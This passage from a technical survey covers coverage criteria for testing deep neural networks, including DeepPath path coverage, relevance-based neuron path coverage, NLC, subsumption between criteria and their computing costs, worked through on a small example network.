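| Full state path coverage (l-FSP) | Every combination of states | 2^l |

The small network has nine two-neuron paths between its hidden layers, with four states each, for a total of 36. The inputs P, Q and R put them into these states, where 1 stands for active:

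| Path | P | Q | R | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 | 11 | 00 | 11 | 2 of 4 |
| A1–B2 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 3 of 4 |
| A1–B3 | 10 | 01 | 11 | 3 of 4 |
| A2–B1 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 3 of 4 |
| A2–B2 | 11 | 11 | 00 | 2 of 4 |
| A2–B3 | 10 | 11 | 01 | 3 of 4 |
| A3–B1 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 3 of 4 |
| A3–B2 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 2 of 4 |
| A3–B3 | 00 | 01 | 11 | 3 of 4 |

Full state coverage is 24/36, or 66.7%. Activated path coverage is 8/9, because A3–B2 is the only path whose neurons are never active together. Output activated coverage is 15/18. Adding the input S raises full state coverage to 25/36, because A1 is active on S and B1 is not. Three of the remaining states (A1–B3, A2–B1 and A3–B2 with both neurons inactive) occur only on the input (0, 0), so a test suite without that input can cover at most 33 of the 36 states.

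This calculation is the same as for dense combinatorial coverage in *DeepCT*, except that the two neurons come from adjacent layers instead of the same one. The triplets of Sekhon and Fleming already include such pairs. The calculation doesn't use the graph's weights, so two neurons joined by a weight of zero have four states to cover, like any other pair.

Longer paths are more like execution paths, but their number soon becomes unmanageable. The smaller digit classifier in the *DeepCT* experiments, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, has 4,096 two-neuron paths. These have 16,384 states, slightly fewer states than its within-layer pairs have. Its 131,072 three-neuron paths have just over a million states. In a network with layers of 1,000 neurons, each extra neuron on the path multiplies the number of states by 2,000. The coverage figure also depends on path length, because one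 test always covers 25% of the states of two-neuron paths, 12.5% for three neurons and about 0.1% for ten.

*Survey on Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2020) summarises the DeepPath experiments, which compared the criteria with neuron coverage on three digit classifiers, LeNet-3, LeNet-5 and LeNet-10. Changing the activation threshold affected path coverage more than neuron coverage. Adding adversarial examples to the tests also changed path coverage markedly, which the experimenters took as a sign that the criteria can detect such examples. Neither result is surprising, because path coverage has many more items to cover than neuron coverage. The adversarial experiment needs the same control as the one in *DeepGauge*, an equal number of ordinary images.

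### Dividing the answer among the neurons

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, object that DeepPath's paths are only syntactic, because they follow the network's connections and nobody knows what a given path means for the network's decision. Their method starts from the decision and uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find the neurons responsible for it.

Relevance propagation takes the score of the winning label and divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the input. A neuron i receives this share, called its relevance:

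```
R_i = sum over all neurons j in the next layer of
      R_j × (v_i × w_ij) / (sum of v_k × w_kj over all k in i's layer + e)
```

Here v is a neuron's output, w a weight and e a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The product v × w is the same contribution that contribution coverage uses. Relevance is conserved between layers, so the shares in every layer add up to the winning score. A negative share means the neuron counted against the label.

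As an example, suppose that the small network has an output layer with two labels and the invented scores cat = 2·b1 + b2 and dog = b3, where b1, b2 and b3 are the outputs of B1, B2 and B3. On P these outputs are 0.64, 1.29 and 0, so cat has the higher score, 1.28 + 1.29 = 2.57. The relevance of B1 is 1.28 and that of B2 is 1.29. B1's value of 0.64 consists of 0.78 from A1 and −0.14 from A2, so A1 receives 1.28 × 0.78/0.64 = 1.56 of B1's relevance and A2 receives −0.28. B2 passes 1.17 to A1 and 0.12 to A2. The totals are 2.73 for A1 and −0.16 for A2, which again add up to 2.57.

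| Input | Label | Score | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | cat | 2.57 | 2.73 | −0.16 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Q | cat | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| R | dog | 8 | −1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| S | cat | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

P and S produce the same on/off pattern in the first hidden layer, but the output comes from A1 on P and mostly from A2 on S.

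### Importance-driven coverage

The first coverage criterion to use these scores was limited to one layer. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) argue in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* that criteria based only on a neuron's output ignore what the neuron adds to the decision. A strongly active neuron may raise the score of an incorrect label. They want testers to focus on the most influential neurons, which they consider high-risk.

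The method adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals in a chosen layer, usually the last hidden one. It then uses k-means to group each of these neurons' training outputs into clusters of similar values. The silhouette index, a measure of cluster quality, sets the number of clusters separately for each neuron. Each combination of one cluster per neuron is a test requirement. A test covers the combination whose cluster centres are nearest to its neuron outputs, and importance-driven coverage is the share of combinations covered.

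With P, Q, R and S as training data and m = 2, the totals in the second hidden layer are 1.28 for B1, 16.29 for B2 and 8 for B3, so the method keeps B2 and B3. Q alone supplies 12 of B2's total, so an input with a high score can dominate the total. B2's outputs of 1.29, 12, 0 and 3 split into a high cluster containing only 12 and a low cluster containing the rest. B3's outputs of 0, 8, 8 and 1.4 split into a low cluster of 0 and 1.4 and a high cluster of the two 8s. Both neurons are low on P and S and high on Q, while only B3 is high on R. The four inputs therefore cover three of the four combinations of low and high, or 75%.

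This is combinatorial coverage with t equal to m, made feasible by leaving out most of the neurons. The clusters follow the data, whereas k-multisection coverage cuts every range into equal pieces. But the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Gerasimou and colleagues calculate that using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations. They used between 6 and 12 neurons. Twelve neurons with three clusters each would give 531,441 combinations, of which a test set of 10,000 images could cover at most 1.9%.

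To check whether the method finds important neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues altered up to 10% of the pixels in each test image, choosing those with the highest relevance. They then measured how much the outputs of the selected neurons changed, compared with the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Network | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
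| LeNet-4 | 1.09 | 4.79 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.93 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 47.22 | 112.03 |
| Dave-2 (steering angles) | 1.16 | 2.83 |

The outputs of the selected neurons changed two to five times as much as those of randomly chosen neurons. However, relevance scores determined the choice of both pixels and neurons, so some agreement between the two was likely. Neurons with high relevance also tend to have large outputs, which can decrease by more. Choosing the neurons with the highest average output would have been a stronger baseline than choosing at random.

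### From critical neurons to a decision graph

Xie and colleagues extend the idea to all layers with neuron path coverage (NPC). In each layer, they take the neurons with positive relevance, from highest to lowest, until their total relevance exceeds a share α of the winning score. These are the layer's critical neurons. The input's critical decision path is the sequence of these sets from layer to layer, so one path can contain many chains of individual neurons.

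With α = 0.7, the hidden layers of the small network have these critical neurons:

| Input | Label | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | cat | A1 | B1, B2 |
| Q | cat | A2 | B2 |
| R | dog | A3 | B3 |
| S | cat | A2 | B2 |

Q and S follow the same critical path, although A1 is active on one and inactive on the other. A DeepPath criterion would distinguish them. At α = 0.9 their critical paths differ, because A2's 2.4 does not exceed 90% of the score on S and A1 joins the path.

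A large training set produces too many paths to compare each test with all of them, so Xie and colleagues summarise the paths. They sort the training inputs by predicted label, write each path as a list of ones and zeros with one entry per neuron, and use k-means to divide each label's paths into k clusters. They then merge each cluster into one abstract path, which contains the neurons that are critical for more than a fraction β of the cluster's inputs. The abstract paths together form the decision graph, which serves as the counterpart of a program's control flow graph.

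If P, Q, R and S are the training data and k = 1, the three cat paths form one cluster. B2 is critical for all three inputs, A2 for two, and A1 and B1 for one each. At β = 0.6 the abstract path for cat is A2 followed by B2, which omits P's route through A1. At β = 0.7 the abstract path contains no critical neuron from the first layer. With two clusters for cat, P would have its own abstract path.

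**Structure-based coverage** (SNPC) compares a test's critical path with every abstract path of its predicted label. In each layer, it divides the number of neurons that the two paths share by the number that appear in either. This similarity lies between 0 and 1, and the criterion sorts it into m equal buckets:

```
SNPC = buckets reached / (labels × k × layers × m)
```

A new input, E = (0.1, −0.1), is classified as cat with a score of 2.1. The whole score comes through B2, to which A2 contributes 1.2 and A1 contributes 0.9. At α = 0.7 both A1 and A2 are critical, so the path is A1 and A2 followed by B2. Its similarity to the abstract path for cat is 1/2 in the first layer and 1 in the second. With m = 4 there are 2 × 1 × 2 × 4 = 16 buckets, and E reaches one in each layer, so coverage is 2/16, or 12.5%.

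A high score thus requires tests at every degree of similarity to each abstract path, which is quite different from taking every path once. Some degrees are impossible. Xie and colleagues used 200 buckets, and the lowest requires a similarity above zero but no greater than 1/200, which can't occur in a layer with fewer than 200 neurons. As printed, the definition has no bucket for a similarity of exactly zero, so a layer that shares no critical neuron with the abstract path would add nothing to the score, even though this is the most novel case.

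**Activation-based coverage** (ANPC) also takes into account the sizes of the neurons' outputs. For each cluster of the predicted label, it finds the training input whose critical path is most similar to the test input's. It then measures how far apart the neuron outputs for these two inputs are in each layer, using only the neurons on the abstract path, and assigns each distance to one of m buckets covering distances up to an upper bound.

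For E, the training inputs Q and S tie for the most similar path. The distances for A2 and B2 are 0.2 and 0.9 if the method picks S, but 1.8 and 9.9 if it picks Q. Xie and colleagues used an upper bound of 2 in their experiments, which would put 9.9 out of range, so it would not be counted. Exact ties should be rarer in a large network, but the example shows that two inputs with the same critical path can have very different outputs, and the result depends on which one is the reference.

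### What happened when the critical neurons were switched off

Xie and colleagues tested NPC on five image classifiers: SADL-1 for handwritten digits, SADL-2 and a VGG16 network for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, AlexNet for house numbers, and a second VGG16 network for ten ImageNet categories. To see whether critical paths matter, they set the outputs of each training image's critical neurons to zero and checked whether the label changed. They then repeated the test with only the non-critical neurons set to zero. The table gives the results for α = 0.8, in percent.

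| Network | Neurons on the path | Labels changed, path off | Labels changed, all others off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | 12.8 | 95.8 | 1.9 |
| SADL-2 | 27.2 | 100 | 0 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 13.3 | 100 | 1.5 |
| AlexNet | 29.6 | 100 | 1.2 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 51.9 | 99.8 | 13.9 |

The last column has the more impressive results. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 kept its answer for 98.5% of images with an average of 87% of the neurons in each layer switched off. Two things partly explain this. In a ReLU network, many of those neurons were already outputting zero for the image, so switching them off changed nothing. The critical neurons are also selected because they support the winning label, so a network reduced to them will tend to choose that label. A comparison with the same number of active neurons chosen at random would have shown how much of the effect is due to relevance.

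Within the paths too, neurons with higher relevance affect the label more. When Xie and colleagues switched off a fifth of each path at a time, the most relevant fifth always changed the most labels and the least relevant fifth the fewest. On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, the most relevant fifth changed 97.9% of labels and the least relevant 22.6%. On SADL-2, even the most relevant fifth changed only 9.1% of labels, although switching off the whole path changed all of them, so the evidence in that network seems to be spread over many neurons.

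Images with the same label had more similar paths than images with different labels (for example, a similarity of 0.63 compared with 0.39 on SADL-1). After clustering, the similarity on SADL-1 was 0.71 within a cluster and 0.38 between clusters of the same label. Xie and colleagues conclude that a network can reach the same label in different ways. In their sample images, one cluster of fours contains digits that look like nines. On the ImageNet network, clustering barely changed the similarity within groups (0.549 before and 0.546 after).

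### Errors and evenness of outputs

In the next experiment, Xie and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly classified test images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with images the network misclassified, either ordinary test images or adversarial examples. The number of tests stayed at 1,000, which removes the main flaw of the *DeepGauge* comparison.

Both NPC criteria rose with the number of errors in most cases, and more steadily than neuron, k-multisection, boundary, surprise or importance-driven coverage. Boundary coverage was the most erratic. K-multisection coverage rose with ordinary errors but fell on three networks when adversarial examples replaced ordinary images, perhaps because adversarial examples push neurons out of their usual ranges. However, Xie and colleagues divided each criterion's changes by the range of those changes before plotting them, so the plots show the direction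 of the effect but not its size. A steady rise of a tenth of a percentage point would look the same as a steady rise of twenty points.

A third experiment examined whether coverage is higher when the network's answers are spread evenly over the labels. The measure, output impartiality, is based on entropy. It is zero if all tests receive the same label and highest if every label is equally common. Starting from 100 or 500 images, Xie and colleagues used a tool that combines adversarial attacks with a preference for diversity to generate between 48 and 171 test suites per network, all the same size as the original. They left out the ImageNet network, because all its adversarial examples received the same label. These are the correlations between coverage and impartiality for suites of 500 images:

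| Network | SNPC | ANPC | Importance-driven | KMNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | 0.87 | 0.34 | −0.71 | 0.64 |
| SADL-2 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| AlexNet | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

The correlation for neuron coverage was zero at all four thresholds, most likely because every suite had the same coverage. Xie and colleagues report an average of 0.89 for ANPC, but its four individual values average 0.49, slightly below the figure for k-multisection coverage. For suites of 100 images, they report an average of 0.60, although the individual values average 0.30. The reported averages for SNPC, 0.61 and 0.87, match its individual values.

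SNPC's high correlation comes largely from its definition. Each label has its own buckets, and a test can reach only those of its predicted label. With ten labels, a suite whose tests all receive the same label can cover at most 10%. Counting how often each label occurs would measure evenness perfectly without looking inside the network. The result shows that SNPC usefully steers a test generator towards varied labels, but it is weak evidence that the criterion captures how the network computes its predictions.

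Scoring 1,000 images with SNPC took from 9 seconds on SADL-1 to 2 minutes on the ImageNet network, compared with 0.7 to 30 seconds for neuron coverage. The NPC figures exclude the one-off calculation of critical paths for all the training data.

### How far the analogy with program paths holds

A program's path determines its output, but a critical decision path can only be computed after the network has produced its output, because relevance propagation starts from the winning score. If a small change to an image switches the network's answer from cat to dog, the method starts from a different output neuron and may report a completely different path, even if hardly any neuron output has changed. Neurons off the critical path also still compute, unlike program statements off the executed path, and can still matter, as the 13.9% for the ImageNet network shows.

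Relevance also measures contributions to only one label's score, while the decision depends on how the labels' scores compare. On S, cat scores 3 and dog 1.4. A2 contributes 2.4 to the cat score and A1 only 0.6, so A2 is the critical neuron at α = 0.7. But A2 also adds 1.6 to the dog score, while A1 lowers it by 0.2. Each neuron therefore accounts for 0.8 of cat's lead of 1.6, yet the critical path leaves out A1.

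Small changes in the input can redistribute relevance abruptly as well. For x₁ = 0.1, B1 switches off when x₂ falls below −0.05:

| x₂ | Cat score | Relevance of A1 | Relevance of A2 | Critical in first layer (α = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.049 | 1.673 | 2.457 | −0.784 | A1 |
| −0.051 | 1.659 | 1.047 | 0.612 | A1, A2 |

The score changes by less than 1%, but A2 goes from counting against the label to supplying more than a third of the label's score. Just before B1 switches off, a large positive and a large negative contribution nearly cancel in it, and relevance propagation passes both back. Other ways of dividing the score treat such cases differently. Both research groups say that another explanation method could replace relevance propagation. This makes their criteria flexible, but a test suite's coverage then depends on the method chosen.

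Because NPC relies on predicted labels, it can miss one kind of error. Xie and colleagues distinguish two causes of error. An input may trigger logic that the network never learned, or it may trigger the wrong learned logic, as when a dog follows the critical path of a cat. Only the first produces a path that is unusual under NPC. In the second case, NPC compares the misclassified dog with the abstract paths for cat, and the dog matches them closely enough to fall into buckets that ordinary cats have already covered.

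NPC is also limited to classifiers, apparently because it groups its paths by label, and networks that predict a number have no labels. Xie and colleagues attribute the limit to relevance propagation, which they say does not support such networks. But Gerasimou and colleagues had already applied relevance propagation to Dave-2, which predicts steering angles.

The decision graph also depends on the clustering, whereas a program's control flow graph doesn't depend on any setting of this kind. Xie and colleagues chose k and β by switching off each abstract path for all the inputs in its cluster. On AlexNet with β = 0.9, this changed 51% of labels with one cluster per label, 80% with four and 93% with ten. Merging all of a label's paths into one evidently lost neurons that mattered to many of its images. Xie and colleagues use the same k for every label, which they name as a limitation because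 some labels may need more clusters than others.

The analogy with data flow is even weaker. Definition-use coverage follows values through a program, but ANPC measures how far a few neuron outputs are from those of a training input. This makes ANPC closer to surprise coverage restricted to selected neurons.

### Critical paths as a Markov chain

*Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems* (Shi, Yin and Shi, 2025) summarises critical paths by how often they lead from one neuron to another. In a Markov chain, the probability of moving to each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state. As Guo and colleagues describe the method, it turns critical decision paths into two such chains, one for the training data and one for the tests. It compares their transition probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities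 are identical and grows the more they differ. The method then sorts the divergences for each layer into buckets, and coverage is the share of buckets reached.

Suppose that half of the transitions from A1 lead to B1 in training and half lead to B2. If 90% lead to B1 in testing, the divergence from the training probabilities is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A transition that occurs in testing but never in training would make the divergence infinite, so an implementation needs a rule for such cases, which are often the most interesting.

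Frequencies add information that NPC's β reduces to a yes or no. Guo and colleagues also class the criterion, unlike NPC, as suitable for both classification and regression. However, a Markov chain records only single-step transitions. If training paths run from A1 through B1 to a neuron C1, and from A2 through B1 to C2, then a test that goes from A1 through B1 to C2 uses only familiar transitions, so the chain cannot show that the path as a whole is new.

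Critical neuron paths can also be used to generate tests. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) do this in *DeepCNP* by aligning the paths. They argue that coverage-guided generators have difficulty finding defects in a network's decision logic and depend on activation thresholds that testers set from experience.

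## What a coverage figure means and what it costs to compute

We can tell from the definitions of the four groups of criteria, without experiments, which criteria are stricter than others, whether a tester can use a coverage percentage to decide when to stop testing, and how much work the percentage takes to compute.

### When one criterion includes another

Criterion A subsumes criterion B if every test suite that fully satisfies A also fully satisfies B. Sun, Huang and colleagues express the same relation the other way round and call B weaker than A:

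```
B is weaker than A if, for every test suite T,
coverage of T under B < 100%  implies  coverage of T under A < 100%
```

By this definition, neuron coverage is weaker than SS coverage. If a test suite has full SS coverage, it covers every neuron pair, and each hidden neuron belongs to at least one pair, as either the condition neuron or the decision neuron. For that pair, the suite contains two inputs between which both neurons change sign. The hidden neuron is therefore active on one of those inputs, which is all that neuron coverage requires.

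The proof only works if both criteria use the same activation threshold. For example, eight inputs earlier gave the small network full SS coverage. Dividing them all by 1,000 changes no signs, because the network has no biases, so SS coverage stays at 100%. But no neuron then outputs more than 0.18, so neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 is zero.

Sun and colleagues prove several more relations and summarise them in a diagram, which amounts to this table:

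| Full coverage under | Implies full coverage under |
|---|---|
| K-multisection | Neuron coverage |
| SS | Neuron coverage |
| VS | Neuron coverage, top-k neuron coverage |
| SV | K-multisection, upper boundary coverage |
| VV | K-multisection, upper boundary coverage, top-k neuron coverage |
| Safety coverage | SS |

Most of the relations for VS, SV and VV hold only for a value function designed to make them hold. For SV to imply k-multisection coverage, the function must require the decision neuron's output to fall into one particular section, so k sections need k functions. Sun and colleagues' SV experiments used a function that requires the value to at least double, which does not guarantee k-multisection coverage.

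Safety coverage, at the top of the diagram, requires a test for every pattern of active and inactive neurons across the whole network. In the small network, only 13 of the 64 conceivable patterns can occur, and the one with all neurons inactive occurs only on the input (0, 0). P, Q, R and S produce four of the 13, and the eight inputs with full SS coverage produce eight. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that reaching full safety coverage is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

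The theorem that safety coverage is stricter than SS coverage holds only if testers first remove the pairs that no test suite can cover. SS coverage depends only on signs, and a test suite with every possible pattern includes every sign change that any two inputs could show. But some pairs require a sign change that never happens. For example, a decision neuron with the value −a − b − 1, where a and b are outputs of ReLU neurons and so never negative, is inactive on every input. If its pairs stay on the list, SS coverage remains below 100% even when safety coverage is complete.

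### Why a stricter criterion may miss more faults

Subsumption concerns full coverage only. Below 100%, two criteria can rank test suites in opposite orders, even if one subsumes the other:

| Test suite | Neuron coverage | SS coverage |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 83% | 22% |
| Q and R | 100% | 0% |

A suite with full coverage under the stricter criterion may miss a fault that a suite with full coverage under the weaker one finds. Suppose the small network answers wrongly whenever A1, A3, B1 and B3 are active and the other two neurons are not. R produces this pattern, so the suite of Q and R, which has full neuron coverage, exposes the fault. None of the eight inputs with full SS coverage produces it. Subsumption guarantees that those eight inputs activate every neuron, but they may not activate them in the same combinations as another suite. Kim and colleagues note that no theory guarantees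 that a subsuming criterion finds more faults, and that experiments haven't settled the question.

They also expect that most pairs of criteria for neural networks are incomparable, meaning that neither subsumes the other. Two-way combination coverage and SS coverage are one such pair. If a neuron at exactly zero counts as inactive, the five inputs P, Q, R, (0, 0) and (−1, −0.5) cover all 24 two-way states in the small network but only four of the nine SS pairs. The eight inputs that cover all nine SS pairs leave three of the 24 states uncovered.

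### What a measure needs to work as a coverage criterion

Kim and colleagues require that coverage never falls when tests are added, doesn't depend on the order of the tests, and has a known maximum. Any criterion that counts how many items on a fixed list the tests exercise meets all three requirements, because a new test can't undo what earlier tests exercised, the same tests exercise the same items in any order, and the maximum is the length of the list.

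Neural coverage (NLC), the layer-wise measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, has no such list. They wanted a criterion to meet eight requirements:

1. It describes the continuous outputs of neurons precisely.
2. It reflects correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how the outputs within a layer are distributed.
4. It takes into account how densely the outputs fill different regions.
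5. It can incorporate knowledge from the training data.
6. Software can compute it with matrix operations, which run fast on modern hardware.
7. Updating it for a new test takes little work.
8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

By their assessment, none of twelve earlier criteria meets all eight requirements. NLC uses the covariance between every two neurons in a layer, including each neuron with itself, which gives the neuron's variance. For a layer of m neurons:

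```
cov(a, b)   = mean over the tests of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)
layer score = (sum of |cov(a, b)| over all neurons a and b in the layer) / m²
NLC         = sum of all layer scores
```

For P, Q and R, the hidden layers of the small network score 0.30 and 8.31, which add up to an NLC of 8.61. Multiplying all three inputs by ten multiplies every covariance by 100 and raises NLC to 861. The score therefore has no upper limit and can't be converted into a percentage.

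It can also fall when tests are added. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron with the values +10 and −10 on two tests. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with the values +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the suite.

Because variance can fall as tests are added, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it rises. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests don't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 after the other two. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test sets of three image classifiers 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet, enough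 to obscure a modest difference between two test suites.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum for NLC and advise developers to raise it as far as they can. They suggest that when the variance stays constant or tends to fall, tests have explored nearly all of the behaviour. The example contradicts this. The variance fell because the new tests reached values between −10 and +10, which no earlier test had reached.

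The formula also loses some of the information that NLC was meant to capture. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, where every neuron has a variance of 4. In one layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. Both layers get the same score, 16/9. Because the layer scores are added together, a layer with large outputs can also dominate the total. The second hidden layer supplies 97% of the small network's score, and in the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer always supplied more than 89%. They recommend a separate figure for each layer, but one test suite may then score higher on some layers and lower on others than another suite.

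Kim and colleagues propose the determinant of a layer's covariance matrix as a better summary of the layer. It measures the volume over which the outputs spread, and it distinguishes the two layers in their example, with values of 56 and 48. But it is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, and a single neuron with a constant output makes it zero for any number of tests. They acknowledge that it takes more computation and does not fix NLC's basic faults.

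A continuous measure need not have all of these faults. The distance between a neuron's smallest and largest values is 20 in the example above, whatever the order of the tests and whether or not the suite includes +5 and −5. But this distance has no known maximum, so someone has to decide which range of values counts as complete to get a percentage. That is the kind of setting Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid. NLC can still be useful for guiding a test generator, as Kim and colleagues agree, because that only requires checking whether a new input raises the score. Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC.

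### The four groups against the same properties

Most criteria in the four groups count items on a fixed list, so they have all three properties. Most of the exceptions depend on statistics of the whole test suite or on comparisons with earlier tests.

| Group | Criteria that lack a property | Examples of requirements no input can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | None of the four main criteria | Corner-case regions below zero for ReLU neurons |
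| Combinations | NLC; top-k patterns (no practical maximum) | Two of the small network's 24 two-way states, if zero counts as active |
| Influence | Causality-aware coverage; gradient vector coverage | Three of the small network's nine connections under contribution coverage |
| Paths | Markov chain coverage | NPC's lowest similarity buckets in layers with few neurons |

In causality-aware coverage, adding test inputs changes the covariances used in each independence test, so an arrow already recovered between two neurons can disappear. Markov chain coverage has a similar weakness because new test inputs change the transition frequencies.

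Gradient vector coverage counts an input as new if its gradients are far enough from all earlier ones, so the result depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose three inputs have the gradients 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the minimum distance is 1. In the order 0, 1.6, 0.8, two inputs count as new. If 0.8 comes first, only that input counts, because the other two are too close to it.

The impossible requirements in the table create a different problem, because nobody knows how much of the known maximum is attainable. Some criteria routinely produce such requirements in ReLU networks, whereas Kim and colleagues cite the view that they are rare in ordinary software. A score of 60% could mean that the other 40% of requirements can still be met or that none of them can. To prove that a requirement is impossible, a tester may have to check every activation pattern of the neurons involved, the same task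 that makes safety coverage impractical.

### What the criteria cost

Ren and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the memory and computing time that each criterion needs, apart from running the network. The table applies these formulas to a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a suite of 10,000 tests. It omits the single pass over the training data that k-multisection coverage needs to find each neuron's range. The memory figures for combinations assume one stored mark per joint state, because a separate mark for each test is unnecessary.

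| Criterion | Values to store | Computing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 10 million | 10¹¹ |
| NLC | 10 million | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Two-way combinations | 20 million | 10¹¹ |
| Three-way combinations | 13 billion | 5 × 10¹³ |
| SS | 9 million | 10¹⁶ |
| Causality-aware, three layers | 3 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Paths of two neurons | 36 million | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
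| Paths of three neurons | 64 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |

Output-range criteria are the only group whose computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If layers were ten times as wide, neuron coverage would take ten times as many steps, NLC and two-way combinations about 100 times as many, and three-way combinations about 1,000 times as many.

Ren and colleagues classify combination and path coverage as exponential and NLC as polynomial, but this comparison depends on the combination size t. A layer of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and NLC computes a covariance for each of them. Two-way coverage therefore takes about as much computation as NLC. The computation grows exponentially only when t or the path length increases.

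SS coverage runs in polynomial time but is the slowest criterion in the table. It compares every test with every other test, so doubling the test suite quadruples the work. The formula probably overstates the number of steps, since it uses the square of the number of neurons. A program can compare two inputs by going through their signs once, layer by layer, which would reduce the total to about 10¹² steps, still 10,000 times as many as neuron coverage needs. Similarly, k-multisection coverage doesn't need to check all k sections, because a single division finds the section that contains a given output. This reduces the number of steps to that of neuron coverage.

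For their study of transformers, Ren and colleagues chose neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, NLC and causality-aware coverage. They left out combination, SS and path coverage because these require a lot of computation, and importance-driven coverage and NPC because both need relevance propagation.

Yuan and colleagues measured how long coverage criteria took to compute for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-50 network. The simplest criteria took 2 to 4 seconds, and NLC took 4.4 seconds. Criteria that compare each input with stored patterns, clusters or training inputs took between 37 seconds and more than seven minutes. Yuan and colleagues had first rewritten the existing criteria as matrix operations, which made them more than 100 times as fast, so the implementation can affect running time as much as the formula does. They left out SS coverage because they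 had found it infeasible for modern networks in a preliminary study.

### What an uncovered item tells a tester

In ordinary software, a line that no test has run usually has one of three explanations. The suite may lack a test for a known requirement, the code may do something useful that nobody wrote down as a requirement, or the line may be dead code. The remedies are, respectively, to add a test, add a requirement or delete the code. The program also shows what a test must do to reach the line. For example, reaching a line under `if z == 2` requires an input that makes z equal to 2.

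An uncovered neuron may also indicate a missing test. If a neuron in a driving network responds to snow and none of the test images contain snow, the tester should add some. But the coverage report identifies the neuron only by its position in the network, so someone still has to find out what it responds to, which may not be anything a person could name.

The second explanation hardly applies, because engineers don't write neurons to implement requirements. They therefore can't trace an uncovered neuron to a function missing from the requirements, and covering a neuron is no evidence that the network meets a requirement.

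The closest equivalent of dead code is a neuron that outputs zero for all the training data. Sun and colleagues describe such a neuron as redundant, and removing it doesn't change the network's answer for any training input. Unlike dead code, it may become active on an input outside the training data and then affect the answer through weights that training stopped correcting once the neuron became inactive for all the data. A tester can remove the neuron or look for inputs that activate it, but shouldn't ignore it.

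Other uncovered items are even harder to interpret. An uncovered pair of neuron states might be impossible, irrelevant to real inputs or a sign of a serious gap in the tests, and the coverage report looks the same in all three cases. An uncovered corner-case region may only mean that the tests resemble the training data, which may be what the tester intended. For SS coverage, the uncovered item is a relation between two inputs, so there may be no single situation to add to the tests.

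Neither a high nor a low coverage total shows how much of a network's behaviour the tests explored. Yuan and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training data alone gave ResNet 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, so the criterion could not guide further testing. In another experiment, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images added nothing to ResNet's boundary coverage, but each image added a new top-10 pattern.

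Kim and colleagues suggest concentrating on the neurons or layers responsible for faulty behaviour, much as developers of ordinary software concentrate on critical functions. This would make uncovered items more relevant, but testers would first need another method to identify those neurons or layers.

### What retraining does to the figure

When a programmer edits one function, most of the program and its coverage stay the same. But retraining a network usually changes nearly all of its weights, so the tester has to run the whole suite again and, for many criteria, recalculate the ranges, clusters or decision graph from the training data. An item such as "section 12 of neuron 305" may no longer refer to the same kind of behaviour. If coverage falls from 80% to 70% after retraining, the tests are no worse than before, and the network isn't necessarily worse either.

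Rescaling a network's weights can change its coverage without changing the function it computes. In the small network, multiplying the weights into A1 by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten makes A1's output ten times as large. Its contributions to B1, B2 and B3 stay the same, so the network gives the same answer to every input. At a threshold of 0.75, P now covers A1 as well as B2, and neuron coverage rises from 17% to 33%. For P, Q and R, NLC rises from 8.61 to 11.45.

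This kind of rescaling does not affect criteria based only on signs, such as neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, two-way combinations, SS coverage and the DeepPath criteria. K-multisection coverage is also unaffected if the tester recalculates the ranges, because they scale with the outputs. These criteria are therefore safer for comparing versions of a network, although ordinary retraining can still change their results.

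### Aviation guidance on machine learning

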